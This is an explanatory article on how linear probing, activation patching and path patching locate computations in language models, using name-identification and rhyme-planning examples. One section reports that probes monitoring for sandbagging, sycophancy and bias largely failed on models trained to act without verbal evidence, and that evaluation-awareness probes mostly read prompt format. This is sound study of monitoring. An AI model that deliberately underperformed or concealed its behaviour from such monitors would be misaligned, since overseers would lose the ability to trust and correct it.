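# How reliably linear probing, activation patching and path patching locate computations in language models

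## What it means to locate a computation in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the network's design and training data, but they do not write the rules the trained network uses to predict a word. Those rules are encoded in billions of learned numbers, and a person can tell almost nothing about them by reading the numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the rules by studying what happens inside the network as it runs. They often start by asking which parts of the network are responsible when it handles a certain kind of sentence correctly.

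*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. A part can be a single neuron or a run of layers. The behaviour is always defined on a particular set of inputs, so a location that is right for one kind of sentence may be wrong for another.

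People need to locate computations correctly to edit the right components, monitor the right internal signals and explain a model's behaviour accurately. But even a correct location may not be enough for editing. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still not give reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the change.

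Linear probing, activation patching and path patching are three common methods for locating computations in a language model. All three produce similar-looking charts of values by layer and token, but a high value means something different in each.

### Two example tasks

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how a model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose it because it uses ordinary language but can be solved by a procedure that a person can state: listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and giving the one left over. If the second half began "Mary gave a drink to", the answer would be "John". Patching uses pairs of sentences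 like these, which differ in only one detail.

The model in that study was GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, which were built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

The other task is to complete a rhyming couplet. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the words "A rhyming couplet:" and a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," followed by a line break. A good second line would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night." An earlier and better-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued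 with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could do this in two ways. It could improvise, writing the line word by word and waiting until the last word to look for one that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could settle on "rabbit" at the line break, before writing any of the second line. Researchers call it forward planning when an internal representation of the later word causes that word to appear, and backward planning when the same representation also shapes the words leading up to it. A reader can't tell from the finished couplet whether the model improvised or planned, so answering the question requires examining the model's internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account for general readers, reports that the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan and found that it did. Studies of other models have since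 reached different conclusions.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models in these studies are all transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. These differences matter for the couplet because "the newline" is not quite the same place in every model. Ma and Rui note that Gemma 3 treats the comma and the line break after "fright" as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 combine them into one.

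A language model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, at each token's position in the sequence. The vector starts out representing the token and its place in the text, and a stack of layers then revises it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Gemma-3-27B has 62, with vectors of 5,376 numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B has 80, with vectors of 8,192. The vector that a model computes at a given layer and position is an activation. Researchers call the running vector at one position across the layers the residual stream.

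Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it. Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both read the stream and add their output back in. If hₗ stands for the stream at some position after layer l, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output of layer l) + (MLP output of layer l).

Applying the same equation to hₗ₋₁, and so on down to the bottom, gives the stream as one long sum: the starting vector plus everything that every head and MLP has added at that position so far. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, most of which, as Barez and colleagues explain, researchers can fold into the neighbouring weights.)

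Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. For each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it may read from, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies. In the Mary sentence, a head at the final "to" can put most of its weight on "Mary" and add a signal that stands for that name to the stream at "to". GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all.

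A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it is also limited to what those earlier positions hold at the same depth. Suppose the stream at "fright" acquired some information about rhyme only at layer 30. At later positions, heads in layer 31 and above could read it, but heads in lower layers could not, so the model would have to compute it again to use it there.

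The MLP processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a large set of neurons and adds the result back to the vector, so it can combine or transform information that attention has already brought there. Some studies have also found that MLPs retrieve stored facts.

After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary (262,208 in Gemma-3-27B). Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The difference between two logits therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities, which is why Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". In GPT-2 small, the difference averaged 3.56 on their sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

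To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. No position can read from later ones, so the activations at earlier positions stay the same. Any information about a coming rhyme in the activations at the newline is therefore fixed before the model writes the first word of the second line, which makes the newline a natural place to look for a plan.

A site here means a particular layer and token position, or a component there. Even a short sentence has many sites. If each word and the comma count as one token, the Mary sentence has 14 positions, which gives 168 places to inspect the residual stream of GPT-2 small and 2,016 outputs of individual heads.

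### Why the same fact turns up in many places

The additive design makes computations harder to locate. Elhage and colleagues observe that information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. The stream has thousands of dimensions, so components can write in different directions without overwriting each other. A fact that the model computes at layer 5 may still be readable at layers 6, 20 and 40. Attention heads can also copy it to other positions, where it persists in the same way.

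Information does not always persist in the residual stream. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons communicating through it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read. But information usually remains after the step that produced it, so finding it at layer 20 does not show that the model computed it there or that anything at layer 20 depends on it.

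*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case. A classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of task from Chameleon-7B's activations was 100% accurate at each of 32 layers, so its accuracy did not help locate the computation. But when the experimenters changed the activations along one chosen direction, the effect was largest at layer 5.

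### Present, used and routed

"The rhyme is at the newline" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

| Claim | Method | What it would mean for the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present at a site | Linear probing | A simple classifier can predict "night" from the activation at the newline |
| The model uses the information there | Activation patching | Swapping in the newline activation from a run with a different rhyme changes how the second line ends |
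| The information travels by a given route | Path patching | The rhyme passes from "fright" to the newline through particular attention heads, and from there to the output |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations at a given site. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the property is decodable at that site. But the probe is not part of the model, and Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that probing can reveal a correlation between activations and a property without showing that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. For the couplet, Ma and Rui raise the possibility that heads at the newline attend to "fright" and store information about its sound there, which no later computation uses. A probe would find the rhyme at the newline, but the model could still attend directly to "fright" when it reached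 the end of the second line.

To show that a model uses information at a site, a researcher has to intervene there. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures the change in output. For example, suppose a researcher patches the newline activation from a couplet about "fear" into the run about "fright". If the second line now ends in "appear", something in that activation affected the ending. Information is causally used at a site when changing it there changes the output through the model's ordinary computation. A change in output is not enough to establish this, because a patch can also push a model into behaviour that it would not otherwise show.

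Philosophers have made the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a pattern of activations represents something only if, among other conditions, the system uses the pattern's information to perform its task. The paper notes a drawback, which is that the result is then relative to one task and less informative about the model in general.

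A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, which is a practical problem for monitoring. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, along with a set of features, which are directions in the activations that a separate method identifies. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. Someone who uses such a probe to monitor for dishonesty may therefore be partly tracking information that has little effect on the model's answers.

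A model could use information that it stores in a form no linear classifier can pick up, so information could play a causal role without passing a linear probe's test for presence. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) calls decodability necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. It is safe to say that decodability is not sufficient, but calling it necessary is too strong if the test is a linear probe.

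We can know that a site affects the output without knowing the route its effect takes. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and any later component can read the sum, so there are many possible routes. A network of two blocks, each of which the signal can pass through or skip, has four routes from input to output, and each further block doubles the number. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if each layer's attention and MLP are counted separately, which gives nearly 17 million routes, even without distinguishing individual heads or positions.

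*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which component A and a later component B both affect the output. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, because a change to A reaches everything after it. Path patching can show whether A affects the output directly, because it lets the change travel only along chosen connections.

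The planning question depends on which path the information takes. At the end of the second line, a model could get its rhyme directly from "fright", which attention can still read, or through the newline, or both ways. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that claims about paths are strictly more expressive than claims about components. A list of important sites could include both "fright" and the newline without showing whether the rhyme information passed from one to the other.

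## How linear probes work and what their accuracy shows

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs the language model on many texts, records the activation at one layer and one token position in each, and labels each activation with the property of interest. For the couplet, the researcher might record the activation after layer 30 at the newline and label it with the word that ended the second line.

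The probe turns an activation h into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W has one row of weights per label. Multiplying a row by the activation and adding the matching number from b gives a score for that label. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities, as it does with a language model's logits. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct labels more probable. With only two labels, training amounts to finding one direction in the activations and a cut-off along it.

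The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training, and repeats the training and testing at every layer and at several positions to chart the accuracies. Ma and Rui trained each of their rhyme probes on 1,000 couplets, in ten passes, and tested it on 200 others. With 200 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is too large to rank layers whose accuracies differ by a few points.

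Linear probing takes little compute. The researcher runs the model once on each text, stores the activations and trains as many small classifiers on them as needed. This let Ma and Rui cover three families of models at more than ten sizes. The model runs normally, so the data contains only activations that it produced without intervention. Probes can also find information that is missing from the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which a model had given the wrong answer, and a probe on the last layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of them, compared with about 2% for guessing.

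### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. A powerful enough classifier with enough training data might learn the task itself, using the activations only to tell words apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a measure of this called selectivity. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They then made a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

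| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is slightly better at the real task, but it can learn arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. The linear probe is more selective, though it also memorised many of the arbitrary labels.

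Linear probes can be large. Each of Ma and Rui's probes has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, which comes to about 1.4 billion weights for Gemma-3-27B. Testing on new couplets would expose a probe that had memorised particular couplets, but not one that had memorised which endings tend to follow which first-line words, if the same words occur in both the training and test couplets.

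Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the worry altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and an activation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty after seeing it. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus the loss gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and an activation that encodes the answer. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since much of knowing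 a language is remembering words.

This reply is hard to fault as a claim about information, but it doesn't help locate anything. Pimentel and colleagues point out that two different sentences will practically never produce the same activation. In principle, then, someone could recover the whole sentence from the activation, so the activation must contain all the information about the label that the sentence does. The same holds at any layer where different sentences give different activations, so measuring the amount of information can't single out a layer. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave the question of how to measure that to others. This is a good reason to use linear probes for localisation. An unlimited probe could work out the rhyme from the newline activation at almost any layer, while a linear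 probe succeeds only where the rhyme is in a form that is easy to read.

One way to measure ease of extraction comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose that one person has the activations and the labels, another has only the activations, and the first wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both people train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have gone across:

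L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the property is easy to extract, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total length L stays small. Their second version sends the probe's weights explicitly and gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger probe. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels had a longer description length, taking 302 kilobits to send compared with 173 for the real ones. At this layer, accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

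However, these corrections rank ELMo's first two context-sensitive layers differently for the same property. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both real and random labels. Voita and Titov's description length was also better on the first layer (96 kilobits against 115, where shorter is better).

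*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises another problem with selectivity. A probe can memorise a word's random label only if it can recognise the word from the activation, so the control score depends on the activation as well as the probe. Control tasks assume it depends on the probe alone. Selectivity is still useful for comparing two probes on the same activations, but it is harder to interpret when the activations differ, as they do between layers.

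### Whether the probe reads a correlate

A selective probe can still pick up the wrong property. If two properties occur together in the training examples, the probe can fit the labels using either one. For example, after a first line about a sudden fright in the dark, "night" is a likely ending for the second line because it fits both the topic and the rhyme, so a probe that predicts "night" might be using information about the topic.

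*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested how much probes that monitor a model for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias depend on explicit evidence in the text. In the usual evaluations, the text often reveals the behaviour. For example, a system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write in its reasoning that it is going to. The experimenters filtered out the tokens containing such evidence and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

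They also trained models to show the behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging score is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models may still have represented the behaviour internally in a way these probes missed, but the high scores in the unfiltered evaluations were not evidence that they did.

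*The Illusion of Intent* reports a more drastic result for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means that when a harmful request was compared with a harmless one, the probes scored the harmless one as more malicious over 90% of the time. Losing all signal would have left AUROC near 0.5, so the probes must have been responding to something in the remaining text that pointed to the wrong label.

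A probe can also respond to the layout of the text when layout correlates with the property being studied. Several studies had used probes to argue that models can tell when they are being tested. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated the purpose of a prompt from its format and found that the probes mostly responded to the format. Control tasks would not have revealed any of these problems, because format and vocabulary are present in the activations and a linear probe can read them without memorising.

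### Why the best layer may not be where the computation happens

Probe accuracy tends to rise across layers and then level off, because information usually persists in the residual stream. Where it levels off, noise can determine which layer has the highest accuracy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed OLMo-3 7B, a 32-layer model, for moral content at different stages of its training. By the middle of training, accuracy was close to 100% at many layers, and the best layer then changed with the random seed used to train the probe.

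The best layer also depends on how probes are scored. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect faulty reasoning in two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Layer 23 had the highest AUROC in both, though its lead over most of its neighbours was within the margin of error. A measure of how much information a probe can use peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one.

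*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used linear probes to predict the size of 26 numbers from Chameleon-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations. A linear function with that many weights can fit almost any 26 points exactly, so the fit was perfect at every layer and could not be used to choose between layers. In Llama-3-8B, a different measure, based on distances between activations, was strongest at layer 23, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction affected the model's comparisons of numbers mainly at layer 5.

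Looking for the layer with the steepest rise makes more sense than looking for the peak, because a rise at least suggests that something changed at that layer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the steepest rise in the probe's average score on positive examples. In Gemma-2-2B, they found it at layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. However, their score is the dot product of the activation and the probe's direction, so it can also rise because the activation vectors get longer. Another option is conditional probing, which measures only what a layer adds to a baseline such as the first layer.

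Even a real jump in probe accuracy may come from copying. If the rhyme first becomes decodable at the newline in layer 30, the model may have computed it there, or an attention head may have copied it from "fright", where it had been decodable for many layers.

Later parts of the model may not use the information that the head copied, a possibility Ma and Rui raise for the rhyme. A head that attends to "fright" because its meaning helps predict the next word may also copy information about its sound. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows how much information a model can hold without needing it. When models were asked a question about an image, their residual stream contained decodable information about both the details the question asked about and others it didn't mention.

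Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a comparable network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Accuracy was about 20 points lower for networks that started with random vectors, though still above chance.

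Those networks were much simpler than a modern language model, but the same problem occurs in larger ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* found that, for the truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing a probe's direction from the activations is one way to test whether a model uses the information the probe decodes.

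### Why a failed probe does not show absence

When a linear probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in another form. If the activations for one label cluster around a central point and those for the other label surround them, no flat boundary can separate the two, but a curved one can. Hewitt and Liang found a possible example when they probed ELMo for grammatical links between words. Their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and a neural network reached 92.3%, which they take as a sign that some of the syntactic information in ELMo is not available to the simpler probe. However, the network was just as accurate when the labels were random, so part of its advantage may have been memorisation.

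The researcher may also be looking in the wrong place. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared what a model encodes about combinations of identities, such as religion and party, with survey data. For that pair, the best read-out from the residual stream had a correlation of 0.26 with the surveys, while the best single attention head reached 0.60. The residual stream adds up the outputs of all the heads, which may obscure a signal that is clear in one of them. Picking the best of many heads exaggerates the difference, but heads still did better in five of six types of combination after a correction for this. For the couplet, a negative result at the newline would not rule out that the plan is in the output of one head, or at the comma before the newline.

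Too little training data can have the same effect. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more examples. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations can't contain less information about a word's part of speech than the word alone does. But with only 6,329 training words for Tamil, the probes left 0.58 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and 0.47 with fastText, so they failed to extract information that BERT's activations contained.

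### Baselines for a claim about location

A probe's raw accuracy means little without a baseline because, as Belinkov notes, a probe can decode a good deal even from random features. A natural baseline is an untrained model. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights, and a linear probe on the output reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the best layer of the real model. So nearly all of that accuracy was available from the words themselves, without anything ELMo had learned about context.

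Shuffled labels show how much a probe can achieve by memorising, but a complete shuffle is easy to beat, so a control is more informative if it preserves the structure a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The controls therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. For the couplet, a researcher could give each first-line word a fixed random ending, so that "fright" always goes with "spoon". A probe that learned these pairs at the newline would only be recognising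 the first-line words.

An input-only classifier uses the text but none of the activations. *False Sense of Security* (2025) used a simple statistical classifier based on short runs of words as a baseline for probes that detect harmful requests. For the couplet, the classifier's input should be the first line, or just its last word. If the classifier can predict "night" from "fright" as well as the newline probe can, the probe's success is no evidence of a plan. Ma and Rui used an even simpler baseline for ordinary text, based on word frequencies alone, and found that probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better.

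To support a claim about location, researchers also need to compare a probe's accuracy at different positions. Ma and Rui count the newline as a candidate for planning only if a probe can predict the ending much better there than at other positions, such as the first words of the second line. Without that comparison, a high score at the newline might reflect information available throughout the line.

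Finally, researchers should test the probe on data where properties that merely correlated with the target in training no longer do. In *False Sense of Security*, a probe on a small Gemma 3 model identified harmful requests with 99.6% accuracy on data like its training set, but only 29.5% on another collection of harmful requests. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell from 100% to 16.5% in the same test. A comparable test for the couplet would use first-line words that never appeared in training but rhyme with words that did.

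## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, a researcher can change the activation along the probe's directions and watch the output. The change can erase the information or steer the model, which means pushing the activation towards a different value. For the couplet, a researcher could erase the directions that predict "night" from the newline activation and see whether the second line still rhymes, or add a direction for a different rhyme and see whether the ending changes.

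### Erasing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start from a simple idea: if a model uses a property for a task, it should do worse at the task once the property is gone from its activations. They train a linear classifier to predict the property and then remove the directions it relies on. For a single direction, given by a vector w of length 1, removal means

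h′ = h − (w·h)w.

Removing the classifier's direction w sets the activation's component along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A new classifier can often still predict the property from what remains, so the researchers train one, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear classifier does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe used from BERT's last-layer vectors, which have 768 numbers each, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Its accuracy before any removal was 94%. Removing directions can do damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

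| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 labels) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
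| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but erasing that information did no harm. Erasing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because erasing them removed 738 of each vector's 768 directions. That leaves little information of any kind, and random removal was nearly as destructive. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much harm erasure did, although six properties are too few to establish much.

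Erasure can also remove information other than the property. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels again and retrained the part after the erasure. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends two more precise methods. Mean projection removes only the directions that separate each label's average activation from the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property.

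Even a clear null result applies only to the task and layer tested. In the table above, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer need them in the last.

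### Why a good reading direction can be a useless writing direction

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation:

h′ = h + λw,

where λ sets the strength of the push. If the output moves as expected, and moves more than it does for random pushes of the same length, then the direction affects the output. But if the output stays the same, the model may still use the information.

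Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x₁ = r + n and x₂ = n, where r is the information of interest and n is a small amount of noise that both numbers share. The best probe computes x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly r. Now suppose the next layer computes x₁ + x₂, which is r + 2n. Since n is small, this is nearly r, so the model uses r. But pushing the activation along the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change even though the model uses r.

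| Change to the activation | What the probe reads | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|
| None | r | r + 2n |
| Push by λ along (1, −1) | r + 2λ | r + 2n |
| Push by λ along (1, 0) | r + λ | r + 2n + λ |
| Erase (1, −1) | 0 | r + 2n |
| Erase (1, 0) | −n | n |

Erasing the probe's direction also fails. The probe then reads zero, but the model's result doesn't change. A second round of Elazar and colleagues' procedure would detect this, because what remains is a multiple of x₁ + x₂, which a new classifier could use to predict r. But erasing that too would remove everything, including the noise.

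The example comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine one channel that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier gives both channels equally large weights, so a surgeon who took the weights as a map of the signal could cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues show how to convert the weights w into the pattern a that the signal actually produces in the data. For a single signal,

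a ∝ Σw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. If r and n are uncorrelated, Σ(1, −1) = (Var(r), 0), so the pattern points along (1, 0). That is the direction in which the activation moves when r changes, and pushing along it or erasing it does affect the model in the example. It is also the direction that mean projection would remove.

Transformers could easily create the same problem. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical layer that adds the previous token's activation, transformed by A, to the current one. If v is the direction for toxic content, the result can contain v for a toxic current token and Av for a toxic previous token. A probe trained on texts whose last token is harmless would learn only Av. If the model relies more on v to predict the next token, the best steering direction is a mixture of the two, and the probe can't determine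 the proportions.

The direction that best separates cases can also be a poor one for steering the model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases at layer 12 raised the main score only from 0.132 to 0.156, and made the model refuse or repeat itself. Steering along the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of constraint, raised the score to 0.530. Perhaps averaging cancelled what was specific to each probe and kept what they shared.

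*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods for steering four models towards simple topics. Probes generally did worse than the logit lens, which takes its direction for a word from the weights the model uses to score that word. Those weights connect directly to the output, whereas a probe only has to predict a label. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes probably learned spurious correlations.

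### Erasing information after the model has used it

A task with a known solution makes it easier to judge an erasure test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as "([{}])". The correct closing bracket depends on the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Choosing it doesn't require the depth (the number of brackets open at that point) or the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

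Linear probes could partly predict depth and distance, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between the predicted and true values. Sharma and colleagues then erased the probes' directions and measured accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open. Erasing depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task. In the basic version, erasing two directions for distance also had no effect, while erasing two random directions lowered accuracy by 0.197.

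Before predicting a closing bracket, the second layer's head puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Blocking that one connection lowered accuracy by 0.967, from nearly 1, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

The model may have used depth and distance, even though this looks like a clear case of information that is decodable but unused. The probes and the erasure both applied to the output of the last layer, after the attention step. Erasing depth or distance there can show that the final prediction step doesn't need them, but not whether the attention head used them to find the matching bracket.

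Sharma and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the model did use the directions the probes found. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the positions it can read, and the results determine how much it attends to each. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 directions removed and by 0.890 with 32. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably does use the geometry the probes can decode. However, they don't report a control that removes random directions from the queries and keys. The test needs one because removing 8 random directions from the residual stream had already lowered accuracy by 0.485.

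Another result from Sharma and colleagues shows how an erasure test can miss information the model uses. A linear probe on the last layer identified the type of the bracket to be closed with 100% accuracy, but erasing the direction it found did much less harm than blocking the attention connection. They conclude that the model uses the bracket type in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the model computes its prediction from the last layer's residual stream, so it must also use information about the bracket type there. The erasure probably left some of that information in place.

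### Steering that leaves the answer unchanged

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran a much larger steering test on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many points in training. The test covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints, on four families of tasks with fixed answer formats. For each combination, Xun trained a probe to predict the target property, pushed the activation along the probe's direction, and measured how much the right answer's logit changed relative to the highest logit of any other token.

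The probes' AUROC was at least 0.990 everywhere, even after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training point, steering had an effect within two standard deviations of the average for random vectors of the same length. Of the other five effects, one was positive and four were negative, meaning that steering towards the right answer made it less likely. All four negative effects came from the first 2,000 steps. Chance would put about two of the 48 outside the two-standard-deviation range, so the exceptions are weak evidence either way.

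Many of these models couldn't do the tasks. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the model's own answers started at 0.524, close to guessing, and passed 0.9 only at the end of training. Steering had no effect early in training, which is unsurprising because the model had not yet learned to produce the answer. The probe's AUROC of 0.990 in a barely trained model also suggests that it was reading something simple about the prompt. The results at the end of training are more informative, because the model could answer well by then and steering still had no clear effect.

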